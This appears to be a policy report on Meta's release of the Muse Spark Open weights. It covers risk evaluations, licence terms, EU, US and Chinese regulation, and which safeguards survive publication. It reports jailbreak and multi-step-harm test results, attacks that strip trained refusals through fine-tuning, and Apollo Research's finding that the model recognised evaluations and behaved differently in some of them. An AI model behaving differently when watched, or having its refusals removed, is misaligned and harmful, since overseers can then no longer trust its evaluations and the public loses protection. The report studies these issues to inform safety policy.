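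Meta rated Muse Spark, before safeguards were applied, as high risk for chemical and biological weapons. The model did well enough in tests of laboratory troubleshooting and similar skills that Meta could not rule out that it would contribute substantially to an attack. Meta rated the risks of cyberattacks and of humans losing control of the model as moderate or lower. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Muse Spark solved 65.4 per cent at the first attempt, while Anthropic had reported 93.0 per cent for its closed model Claude Opus 4.6.

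Meta used three kinds of protection to reduce the biological and chemical risk. The system refused dangerous requests, included mechanisms to detect and deter people who kept trying, and let Meta examine patterns in a user's activity over long periods. In tests of the finished service, it refused 98.0 per cent of requests in a set about biological weapons and 99.4 per cent in a set about chemical agents. Meta concluded that the remaining risk was moderate or lower and released the model in its own products.

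That conclusion does not apply to a downloadable version, which would lack user monitoring. Even the refusal scores might not apply, since Meta measured them on the whole service, where other protections could have contributed to the result.

Meta also disclosed that it had not tested what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning Muse Spark for harmful purposes, because it assumed users had no access to the weights. It put off a full assessment of whether the model could help a well-resourced group develop a new kind of biological weapon, saying that the model was available only through Meta's own products. Meta thought this risk might be similar to the others and said a future form of release would trigger the assessment.

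Some of the April results help in judging an open release. Meta gave Muse Spark and three unnamed open-weight models tasks that represent obstacles to a real attack. The strongest open-weight model scored 56.3 on biological threats, ahead of Muse Spark's 50.0, and both scored 92.0 on carrying out an operation. Muse Spark led on chemical threats, by 66.7 to 53.3. If these tests are a good guide, publishing Muse Spark would have added less to what attackers could already do than its "high risk" label suggests. But the other two open-weight models scored much lower on most of these tasks, and tests of unmodified models cannot show how much each would improve if an attacker trained it further.

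Other results counted against opening the model. An automated attacker that adapted its approach over several messages got Muse Spark to break Meta's content rules in 44.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 37.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Human testers outside Meta found several more ways around the safeguards. Meta blocked most of these in its own service before launch, but it could not do so for copies on other people's computers.

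Muse Spark also did poorly on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks that take several steps. It complied in 26.0 per cent of cases, compared with 10.2 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 8.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta treated most of its tests of this kind as a baseline for the future because its service did not yet give the model the connected tools that such attacks require, but anyone who has a model's weights can connect it to any tools they like.

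A final difficulty is that a model may recognise when it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any model it had examined before. Meta investigated and found that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous abilities. The finding does little to weaken Meta's conclusions about the hosted model, which Meta could keep monitoring. But a developer has more reason to worry about such changes in behaviour before a release that it cannot reverse.

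### Meta's rules for opening a model

Meta says its framework covers open releases, controlled access through an API and closed releases, but the standards of evidence differ. For a closed model, Meta considers attackers who use the best available techniques to get around refusals. For an open-weight model, it also considers attackers who can change the model's behaviour through continued training. If Meta is thinking of publishing a model's weights, it commits to training the model in dangerous areas to estimate the most it could do.

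This addresses the main gap in the April report and makes the "high risk" rating harder to lower. If a model refuses almost every dangerous request but an attacker can remove the refusals in an afternoon, those refusals would not reduce the risk of an open release to moderate under Meta's own rules. Meta would need safeguards that survive further training, or evidence that the model was less dangerous than Meta had first thought.

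The framework only illustrates what adequate refusals might look like. In its example, a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time on the biological questions that Meta used in April, and at least 40 per cent of the time under typical attacks. Meta says it may raise these figures for riskier forms of release. Even much higher figures would be weak evidence of how the model would behave after someone retrained it, so they are more useful for judging a hosted service.

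Meta also promises to publish what it finds. It must promptly update a model's safety report when a change in the model's circumstances materially alters the earlier assessment, and the framework gives a move from closed to open release as an example. Safety reports should also include evidence of risks seen in earlier deployments. This evidence would be especially valuable for an opened model, because it would show what Meta learned while it could still watch how people used the model. In the April report, Meta also promised additional reports for versions or forms of release with different risks.

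Meta has followed this practice for changes that kept the model closed. It published a separate report for Contemplating, a mode in which several copies of the model work on a problem together, and limited it to the tests most relevant to that mode. Meta also evaluated the model again for version 1.1, which could do more on users' behalf, citing its "increased affordances". A report on an open version would be the natural next step.

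Until August 2026, the people who decided on a release were close to those who built the model. The framework allowed either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk to approve a release after the review. As Chief AI Officer, Wang was responsible for producing competitive models and could also declare them safe enough to release. Meta's board had a general duty of oversight, but the framework gave it no say over the criteria for individual releases.

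### From May to August

In May 2026 Wang reportedly said that Meta's safety checks had ruled out an open release of Muse Spark. This fits the April report, according to which much of the protection depended on Meta's servers. It is unclear from his reported remark which test the model had failed, or whether Meta had by then studied malicious fine-tuning.

Meta continued to develop the model as a closed product, without releasing its weights. According to the software company Mixpeek, Meta opened version 1.1 to developers through its API on 9 July and launched version 1.2 on 5 August, together with a programming tool called Muse Code.

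Five days after launching version 1.2, Meta announced that it would open the model. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that Meta promised to publish the weights "in the next few weeks". Zuckerberg explained the new direction in a 6,500-word essay. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) describes the essay as an argument for American open models and against restrictions that help foreign competitors. His case was largely economic and political, and it did not depend on Muse Spark having become safer since May.

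On the same day Meta released Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model trained on the outputs of a Muse model. It has 30 billion parameters, which makes it small enough for people to run on their own machines, and Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) notes that it came under Apache 2.0. Glimmer was a substitute, as OpenAI's gpt-oss had been. Developers could use it at once, while Meta kept full control of its larger model for another two months.

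Zuckerberg also announced that a new independent committee of Meta's board will approve the safety criteria for model releases and audit whether releases comply with them, according to Sources (2026), a technology newsletter. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* also reports that the board will have authority over the criteria for future releases.

This is an improvement on a system in which the head of AI could approve his own team's work. Its value depends on details such as the committee's expertise and access to test results. Approving criteria is also different from approving a release. An audit after the weights are released could tighten the rules only for the next model.

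### Muse Spark Open

Meta published Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026, just over nine weeks after promising it and about six months after the first closed launch. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. Mint (2026) reports that it can run on two linked Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory, and that several companies offer it through their own APIs.

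Meta released a modified version of the model its customers had been using. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports, citing the technology site SiliconANGLE, that Meta started from version 1.2 and gave it additional safety training for use outside the controls of Meta's own services. Mixpeek likewise distinguishes the open version from the API model, whose weights Meta has not released. Meta had promised in August to open version 1.2, and it kept that promise in modified form, under its own licence.

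The change was probably sensible, but it means neither the April report nor customers' experience of version 1.2 is a reliable guide to the open version.

AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reports that Meta said Muse Spark Open had "strong safeguards". Meta also said the model had passed release criteria derived from what Mint calls the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The framework Meta applied in April had a different name. Meta has renamed its rules before, when the Frontier AI Framework became the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and it may have done so again, but it may also have changed their content. It is therefore unclear whether Muse Spark Open passed the tests that the earlier framework prescribes for open-weight models.

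When Meta opened Muse Spark, it already had better models to sell. Three days earlier, it had announced Wonder and Wonder Full, two closed models that it compared with the best versions of ChatGPT and Claude. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that, according to Wang, Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Meta's policy now seems much like Musk's rule for Grok, in which the newest models stay closed and older ones may be opened.

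### What Meta has not explained

Meta's statements do not explain the change since May. If safety checks ruled out an open release in May, something must have been different by October, and there are several possible explanations.

The additional safety training may have solved the problem, as Meta's announcement suggests, but this explanation would be convincing only if the training held up against people who tried to remove it. Mint reports that the model passed the company's criteria but gives no results from such a test.

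Wang may have been speaking about an earlier version. Version 1.2 was a different model, and its developers could have dealt with specific weaknesses. But Meta had improved the model's ability to program and act independently, so one would expect some of the risks to have grown. In particular, the April rating for cyberattacks was based on the model's limited ability to hack independently.

By then people could also use Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July. It beat Muse Spark Open by 85 to 76.4 on a programming benchmark, according to results from Meta's own tests reported by Arab48. To argue that its release added little to what people already had, Meta would need evidence about biology and chemistry, where it had seen the greatest danger, and a programming score does not provide it.

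Finally, Meta may have changed its criteria or accepted more risk for the sake of its new strategy. The company announced the strategic case for open models two months before the safety result, which makes this explanation worth considering. The timing does not prove it, because Meta may have completed its tests before the announcement in August. Meta could settle the question by publishing the date and outcome of the decisive tests.

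The board committee's role in the release is also unclear. Zuckerberg announced the committee in August, but the October reports by Mint, AFP and the broadcaster CNA do not mention it. If the committee approved the criteria before Meta released the weights, Muse Spark Open would be the first test of independent oversight at the company. Otherwise, the executives who wanted the release may also have set the standard the model had to meet.

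Meta's promised evaluation report could answer most of these questions. To be useful, it would have to give the model's risk rating before safeguards, describe what happened when testers fine-tuned the model for harmful purposes, and include the postponed assessment of new biological weapons. It should also cover what Meta learned from six months of hosted use. Without that information, outsiders cannot check Meta's reasons for considering the model safe enough.

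### Intervals and promises

Developers have mostly kept promises that came with a definite date or deadline. Baidu, Google DeepMind and Moonshot released their models roughly when they said they would. Vaguer promises took longer to fulfil. Musk promised to open Grok 2 in a "few months" and it took six, while Meta promised a release in a "few weeks" and took nine. These are too few cases to establish a rule, but a customer who plans to move to its own hardware would be unwise to rely on a promise without a date. The table shows the interval from the first closed launch, or from the announcement for GPT-2.

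| Model | Closed launch | Weights published | Interval | What the developer published | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 (largest version) | Almost 9 months | All four sizes, in stages | No date promised |
| Grok-1 | Early November 2023 | 17 March 2024 | About 4½ months | The model before its training as a chatbot | Kept |
| AlphaFold 3 | 8 May 2024 | 11 November 2024 | About 6 months | Code for anyone; weights for approved academics | Kept |
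| ERNIE 4.5 | 16 March 2025 | 30 June 2025 | 3½ months | Ten models of different sizes | Kept |
| Grok 2.5 | August 2024 (as Grok 2) | 23 August 2025 | About 1 year | xAI's best model of the previous year | Late |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | No confirmed release | – | – | First date missed; unmet as far as is known |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | July 2026 | About 11 days | The full-size model | Kept |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October 2026 (preview) | Announced for 27 October 2026 | 3 weeks planned | – | Not yet due in mid-October |
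| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 (version 1.2: 5 August) | 15 October 2026 | About 6 months (version 1.2: 10 weeks) | Version 1.2 with extra safety training | Late, and in modified form |

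## What do licences and laws allow once the weights are out?

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run, change or resell the model, but a licence or law may forbid it. Developers publish weights under licences that permit these uses on certain conditions, and some governments regulate companies that publish or host models. Meta, for instance, released Muse Spark Open under its own Muse Model License, after using the much looser Apache 2.0 for the smaller Muse Glimmer. Licences and laws are effective mainly against companies that courts and regulators can find.

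### What the licences permit

The best-known permissive software licences are the MIT licence and Apache 2.0. Baidu chose Apache 2.0 for ERNIE 4.5, and xAI chose it for Grok-1. Both licences let people use a work for almost any purpose, including commercial ones, as long as they include the copyright notice and licence text when they pass it on. xAI and Moonshot wrote stricter terms for later models. The table compares the permissive licences with the one that xAI (2025) applies to Grok 2, which Musk called Grok 2.5, and the one on the download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*.

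| | Apache 2.0 and MIT | Grok 2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Yes | Yes, for those who follow xAI's acceptable use policy | Yes, but large companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement |
| Hosting for others | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | Yes for small hosts; large ones need the agreement |
| Training other models | Yes | No other general-purpose models; fine-tuning Grok 2 is fine | Yes |
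| Naming | Keep the notices | Display "Powered by xAI" | Display "Kimi K3" in very large products |
| Banned uses | None | Illegal, harmful or abusive uses | None beyond what the law forbids |
| Termination | Under Apache, anyone who sues over patents in the work loses the patent licence | On any breach and after certain lawsuits; the holder must delete all copies | No clause |

The Grok 2 licence text of 4 November 2025 allows commercial use by anyone who, together with their affiliates, follows xAI's acceptable use policy. The policy's main rules are to obey the law, not to harm people or property, and to respect guardrails and not mislead. The licence text supports The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model with its weights*, which said companies could use the model commercially if they followed xAI's guidelines. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release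 in Six Months*, however, described the licence as permitting only non-commercial and research use.

A company still has reason to be careful, because the policy is a separate web page that xAI could rewrite after the company has built a product on the model. The licence leaves open whether the old or the new rules would then apply.

The terms on training also contradict each other. One clause bars people from using Grok 2 or its outputs to create or improve any other general-purpose model, but another places no restrictions on how people use the outputs. A company that trained its own model on Grok 2's outputs could rely on the second clause, and xAI on the first. Courts often give a specific clause priority over a general one, which would help xAI, but they may interpret unclear terms against the company that wrote them.

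The Grok 2 licence also ends if its holder sues anyone on the grounds that the model infringes a copyright or patent, unless the other side sued first. For example, a newspaper that used Grok 2 to search its archive, and then sued xAI for training the model on its articles, would have to delete its copy of Grok 2.

Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recalls that Moonshot licensed the earlier Kimi K2 under MIT terms with one added condition: products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the model's name. Moonshot kept this rule for K3 and added a stricter one for companies that offer "Model as a Service", which means giving others access to a model, for example through an API, with meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data.

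A company in that business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. All their revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to K3. The definition excludes products that offer the model only within a particular feature, as well as services that only pass requests to a model hosted elsewhere.

Suppose a firm earns $30 million a year from accounting software and adds an assistant based on K3. It needs no agreement, because its customers reach the model only through that feature. The naming rule doesn't apply either, because the firm's monthly revenue of $2.5 million is too low. A hosting company with the same revenue does need an agreement. A hosting start-up that earns $5 million does not, but would need one as soon as a large company bought it, because the new owner's revenue would count too.

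The rule covers more than reselling. A large company that sells access to any models needs the agreement before it uses K3 for "any commercial purpose", so a cloud provider would seem to need one even to put K3 into a shopping app. Moonshot exempts only internal use and use through its own products or certified partners.

Meta set the same threshold for Muse Spark Open. Financial Express reports that a company must notify Meta and sign a commercial licence before offering the model through an API or similar service if it and its affiliates had more than $20 million in combined revenue over the past 12 months. Researchers, independent developers and young companies can use the model for free. Meta also lets people distil it into smaller models or train their own variants, so its terms are more generous than xAI's here. TechCentral.ie lists Google's and Amazon's cloud services among those offering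 the model. Both companies are far above the threshold, so they presumably have agreements with Meta.

### Whom a licence can bind

A licence works best against a company that does business openly. A cloud provider advertises the models it offers, so Moonshot or Meta can easily notice if it hosts their model without an agreement. The provider also has money to lose in court and customers who want assurance that the service will continue.

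Xu and Webster, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, call Moonshot's threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it and would therefore need a contract with Moonshot. Xu and Webster see a new risk in this, because the US government has been debating how to block or discourage the use of Chinese open-weight models. A US company can download K3 for its own use without dealing with Moonshot, but a host above the threshold would have to sign a contract and share its revenue, and the government could forbid such contracts much more easily than it could stop downloads. The clause, which Moonshot presumably wrote to earn money, may therefore make K3 easier to restrict.

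Even companies that want to comply may not know how. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Duan (2025) asks whether Kimi K2's naming rule requires a company to display Kimi's name if it uses Kimi to clean a dataset and then trains its own model on the data. Duan also asks what counts as a derivative work of a model, and how a company should count monthly users when the licence lets it pass its rights on to others. The same questions apply to K3 because Moonshot kept the wording. Duan fears a "quagmire of legal noncompliance" as more developers adapt software licences for models. OpenAI had already done this with GPT-2, which it released under a modified MIT licence.

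It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights, because an automated process produces them. If it does not, developers may have to rely on contracts, which bind a company that accepted the terms but may not bind someone who got the file from a friend. Mondaq's *AI Drives Need For New Open Source Licenses* describes one attempt to reduce the uncertainty, the Linux Foundation's OpenMDW licence. It is as permissive as Apache or MIT, but it covers weights, data and documentation together and grants rights under copyright, patent, database and trade-secret law. This reassures users that they have every permission they need, but it does not help developers who want to enforce restrictions.

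A licence cannot stop an anonymous user from misusing a model. Someone who fine-tunes Grok 2 to write scam messages breaches xAI's terms, loses the licence at once and must delete every copy. But xAI cannot detect the breach, identify the user or check that the copies have been deleted. Someone willing to commit fraud is also unlikely to be deterred by a licence.

Bans on harmful use may still help, because they give xAI grounds to act against a company that sells a harmful product under its own name and give websites a reason to remove a modified version of the model. xAI also makes everyone who holds the weights responsible for suitable safety measures, including filters and human oversight. A careful company may well take these measures, but for other holders the clause mostly shifts blame from xAI to them.

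Enforcement is even harder across borders. Wang, Meta's head of AI, expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open, according to TechCentral.ie. If a Chinese host ignored the revenue threshold, Meta might have to sue it in a Chinese court.

### Why permission is hard to withdraw

Apache 2.0's copyright licence is explicitly perpetual and irrevocable. The MIT licence has no such wording, but a developer that tried to revoke it would face opposition from companies that had built products relying on it. Under either licence, the developer can choose stricter terms for its next model, as xAI did with Grok 2 after releasing Grok-1 under Apache 2.0. The old terms still apply to copies already in circulation, and holders can pass those copies on with the same rights, so people can still use Grok-1 under Apache 2.0.

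xAI tried to keep more control over Grok 2 by making the licence revocable. This is a real threat to a company with a public product, which could lose the right to use the model even though it still has the file. It may also have trouble selling its business, since it cannot transfer the licence without xAI's consent. But revocation does little for safety. If xAI discovered a dangerous ability in Grok 2 and revoked every licence, law-abiding companies would probably stop using the model while criminals carried on.

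Moonshot's licence for K3 is not expressly irrevocable, but it has no termination clause either. A host that ignores the conditions has no permission to use the model, so Moonshot could sue it. A company that meets the conditions seems fairly secure, though less so than under Apache 2.0.

### European rules

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers that put general-purpose models, such as large language models, on the European market. Under Article 53, a developer must:

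- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. If they are based outside the EU, they also do not have to appoint a representative there. They still need the copyright policy and the summary. They do not have to publish training code to qualify for these exemptions, although the Open Source Initiative requires it for open-source AI.

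The relief applies only if the licence allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission gave examples of terms that fail this test: limits to non-commercial or research use, bans on redistribution, restrictions that begin above a certain number of users, and a requirement to obtain a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Moonshot and Meta both require large companies to obtain a separate licence for hosting, so their licences would very probably fail. The restriction denies some users the freedoms that the Act requires, even though most users are below the threshold.

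Grok 2 would probably fail for a different reason, which is its ban on training other general-purpose models. The guidelines allow narrow restrictions on dangerous uses, which might cover parts of xAI's acceptable use policy, but the training ban protects xAI from competitors and has little to do with safety. Kimi K2 had a better case, since the Act lets a developer require credit for its work. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's courts could interpret the Act differently.

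Companies therefore have a legal reason, as well as a marketing one, to call their models open source. In ITPro's *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper*, Amanda Brock, the chief executive of the industry body OpenUK, argued that Meta's Llama models were not open source because their licence included a commercial restriction. She also argued that mislabelling matters more now that regulators base exceptions on the term. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) uses a more accurate label, presenting the model as open-weight.

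For the strongest models, the licence makes no difference. A developer loses the relief if its model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters at a time, so it would cross the threshold after about 40 trillion tokens:

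6 × 42 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 10²⁵

That is a plausible amount of text for a leading model, and further training adds to the total. Meta may therefore have to meet all the duties in Article 53, whatever its licence permits.

The developer of a model with systemic risk must also test it (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties are most useful before the weights are public. Afterwards, the developer can still investigate an incident but cannot correct other people's copies. Protecting the weights against theft also becomes pointless. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which Meta refused to sign, ends the commitment to do so once the weights are available for download.

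The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to TechCentral.ie. It can also order the developer to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order would remove Muse Spark Open from Meta's pages and could put pressure on European hosts, but it would not erase the copies people had already saved.

The rules place few duties on people who modify a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who changes a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less. An attacker who did so would still be liable for crimes committed with the model, but would not have to test or document the new version.

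The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models helps a developer less if it opens a formerly closed model than if it publishes the weights from the start. A developer that sold access to the closed model in Europe already had to prepare the documentation that the exemption covers, so opening the model saves it only the work of keeping those documents up to date. The Act therefore gives a company like Meta little reason to choose Apache 2.0 over a licence that lets it charge large hosts.

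### The American debate

The United States has no general federal law requiring developers to get permission before publishing weights. The government came closest to regulating weights with a January 2025 export rule, which would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The rule did not cover published weights, so a developer could have avoided it by opening its model. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025 and two months later included promoting open-weight models in its AI Action Plan.

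The success of Chinese models revived the question of restrictions in 2026. On 24 July, three days before Moonshot released K3's weights, 25 companies and organisations published a letter against a ban, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included:

- model developers, such as Meta, Mistral and Reflection;
- suppliers of hardware and cloud computing, such as Nvidia, Dell, IBM and Microsoft;
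- companies that build on models, such as Palantir, Perplexity and Replit;
- investors, such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator;
- the Linux Foundation, Mozilla and Hugging Face.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access to leading closed models, were not among the original signatories. Most of the companies that signed have a commercial interest in cheap and widely available models, so the list of signatories is weak evidence of a consensus, though their interest does not make their arguments wrong. Meta signed while Muse Spark was still closed and announced 17 days later that it would open the model.

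The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It mainly replies that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that many outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses. The signatories add that closed models are not safe by default, since outsiders can breach or misuse them and cannot see some of their failures. They ask the government to fund computing power and shared datasets for researchers and start-ups, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

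They also want protections to address "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a hosted model, which the developer can change when harm appears, but it is riskier for published weights, because neither the developer nor the government can withdraw them by the time a harm has been demonstrated. To prevent such harm, a rule would have to apply before release and rely on evidence from tests.

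The letter separates ordinary distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs, from unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models. The signatories want targeted legal and commercial measures against the unlawful efforts but no broad limits on ordinary distillation. Meta's licence permits distillation, which is consistent with this position. The licence fits less well with the letter's claim that open weights create competition among cloud services. Less than three months after signing the letter, Meta required large cloud services to get its agreement before hosting Muse Spark Open.

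Few people support a complete ban on releasing model weights, even among developers of closed models. Anthropic, for example, prefers targeted controls. The practical disagreement is therefore about which models the government should restrict, on what evidence, and at what point before release.

### Does publishing weights count as deployment?

Some states have gone further than the federal government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

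The law defines deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. Publishing weights fits this definition because it lets others modify and copy the model. The law also requires large developers to explain how they secure "unreleased" weights, so the legislature evidently expected developers to release some weights.

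The law may not require another report when a developer publishes the exact weights of a model it has already deployed as a hosted service, because the model is neither new nor modified. Yet publishing the weights could change the risk much more than moving from one hosted version to another. A developer that adds safety training before release, as Meta did with Muse Spark Open, is more likely to owe a new report than one that publishes the original unchanged.

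In any case, the law will not apply to many opened models, because it covers only those whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. To reach that level, by the estimate used above, a model with Muse Spark Open's 42 billion active parameters would need about 400 trillion training tokens or a very large amount of further training.

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in 2025, used a similar definition of deployment. The bill would also have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers releasing open models would have found this ban much harder to meet than a duty to publish a report, because they would have had to consider what people could do after removing the safeguards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to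 California's law, which relies on disclosure.

Disclosure rules can still influence a decision to open a model, because a company that must publish its assessment has to make one and can be penalised for false statements. But neither approach gives a state power over copies that people have already downloaded.

### China's official position

China's government promotes open models while regulating the services that use them. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" policy, which calls for a thriving open-source ecosystem and projects with international influence. The government's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published a month earlier, also supports open-source communities and wider access to the technology.

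China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They apply to organisations that offer such services to the public in China, including through an API. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the Chinese public are exempt.

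Under China's measures, a developer that only publishes a model's weights seems to have fewer duties than one that runs a chatbot, though the measures do not mention open weights specifically. When a developer like Moonshot or Baidu opens a model, the rules still cover its own hosted service, and any other company that offers the model to the public has the same duties. A Chinese company that hosted Muse Spark Open would have to meet China's content and security requirements, even with Meta's permission.

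## Which safeguards survive when the weights are public?

An anonymous user can ignore a licence, so protection against misuse must come mostly from the model or the systems around it. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) distinguishes three places where a developer can limit what a model does: the data it learns from, the training that adjusts its weights, and the deployed system, with its filters and limits on tools. Safeguards in the data or training are model-level and come with the weights, while those in the deployed system are system-level and stay on the developer's servers.

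### One harmful request, hosted and downloaded

Suppose someone wants to ask a hosted chat service how to make a virus more contagious. The developer may refuse to give them an account. If they get one, an input filter, often a small separate model, reads the request and can block it. If the request gets through, the main model may refuse because its developer trained it to. If it answers anyway, an output filter can stop the answer before the user sees it. Monitoring software also looks for patterns across many requests, such as a dangerous question split into harmless-looking pieces, and the developer can ban the user.

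Someone who runs a downloaded copy of a model has to get past only its trained refusals. Developers can also publish filters, such as the Qwen3Guard safety classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team, but the person running the model decides whether to use them. Tse and colleagues think such add-ons help to prevent accidents, deter unskilled wrongdoers and give companies a starting point for their own protections.

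| Step | Downloaded copy | What a cloud host could restore |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Gone | Checks on its own customers |
| Input filter | Optional | A filter that customers cannot switch off |
| Trained refusal | Present, but removable | The original refusals, if it serves only the unmodified model |
| Output filter | Optional | As with the input filter |
| Monitoring | Gone | Monitoring of its own service |
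| Ban | Gone | A ban from its own service |

Losing several layers at once can greatly increase the risk. If the input filter, the model's refusal and the output filter each missed one harmful request in ten, and failed independently, one request in 1,000 would get past all three. With only the refusal left, one in ten would succeed, and with no layers left, all of them would. In practice, more than one in 1,000 would get past the hosted service, because attackers look for wording that defeats every layer. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that easily found tricks can bypass even the filters on leading closed models.

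A cloud company that sells access to an opened model can rebuild most of the hosted service's protections. Meta requires large hosts of Muse Spark Open to sign an agreement, so it could require filters and monitoring. But a user banned by one host can go to a less careful one, and a customer who rents processors and installs the model there is as free as someone using their own machine. Websites that distribute weights can also remove dangerous versions, although Tse and colleagues report that restrictions on the original model often disappear when people upload modified copies.

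Hosts can also label what a model produces, for example with an invisible watermark in an image. Someone with a local copy can leave the label out, which makes it harder to recognise fakes or trace their source.

Some safeguards do not depend on the developer. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) points to banks that block suspicious payments, security firms that repair software, and suppliers that control the ingredients of weapons. These work equally well against users of open and closed models. They are strongest when a crime requires something physical or a regulated service, and much weaker when the model's output is itself the harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

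### How durable are trained refusals?

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its trained refusals by training it further. Developers have tried to make this harder. One approach is to simulate attempts to modify the model during its original training, and adjust the weights until those attempts fail or ruin the model's useful abilities. Ideally, removing the safeguard would then take nearly as much work as training a new model.

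Current methods are far from that goal. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, including five models whose makers had added special defences. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how willing, specific and convincing they were, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general knowledge test. For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74.

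The defence that helped most in this comparison lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on general knowledge before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack, and in the best case one cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might therefore stop a careless or half-hearted attempt, but not a determined one.

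Most of the models had no more than 8 billion parameters, but a few tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results. Larger models may be a greater concern. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models.

Developers' own tests of a defence may overstate its strength. Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing new defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of hostile training, where a step is one update of the weights. When other researchers test the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred steps. This is a reason for outside researchers to test Meta's additional safety training for Muse Spark Open.

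Refusals can also weaken by accident. When a company trains a model on its own harmless documents, the model may refuse less often afterwards, and the company may not notice. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn that standard tests often miss such changes. A business that adapts an opened model should therefore test the model's safety again, even if it trusts the original.

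*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that restricting weights would not solve this problem, because many closed models can be fine-tuned through an API. Researchers have removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way. Closed models still carry less risk, however. The host can inspect the fine-tuning data, although attackers can disguise it, and can delete the modified model because it stays on the host's servers.

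### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A more durable approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. A refusal only stops a model from using what it knows, but if the model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed mainly in their training data. The researchers trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats.

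Their filter worked in two stages. A keyword list flagged documents containing at least two suspicious terms, and a small trained classifier then selected which of these to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. In the final phase, using the classifier roughly halved the share of documents removed, from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train a model.

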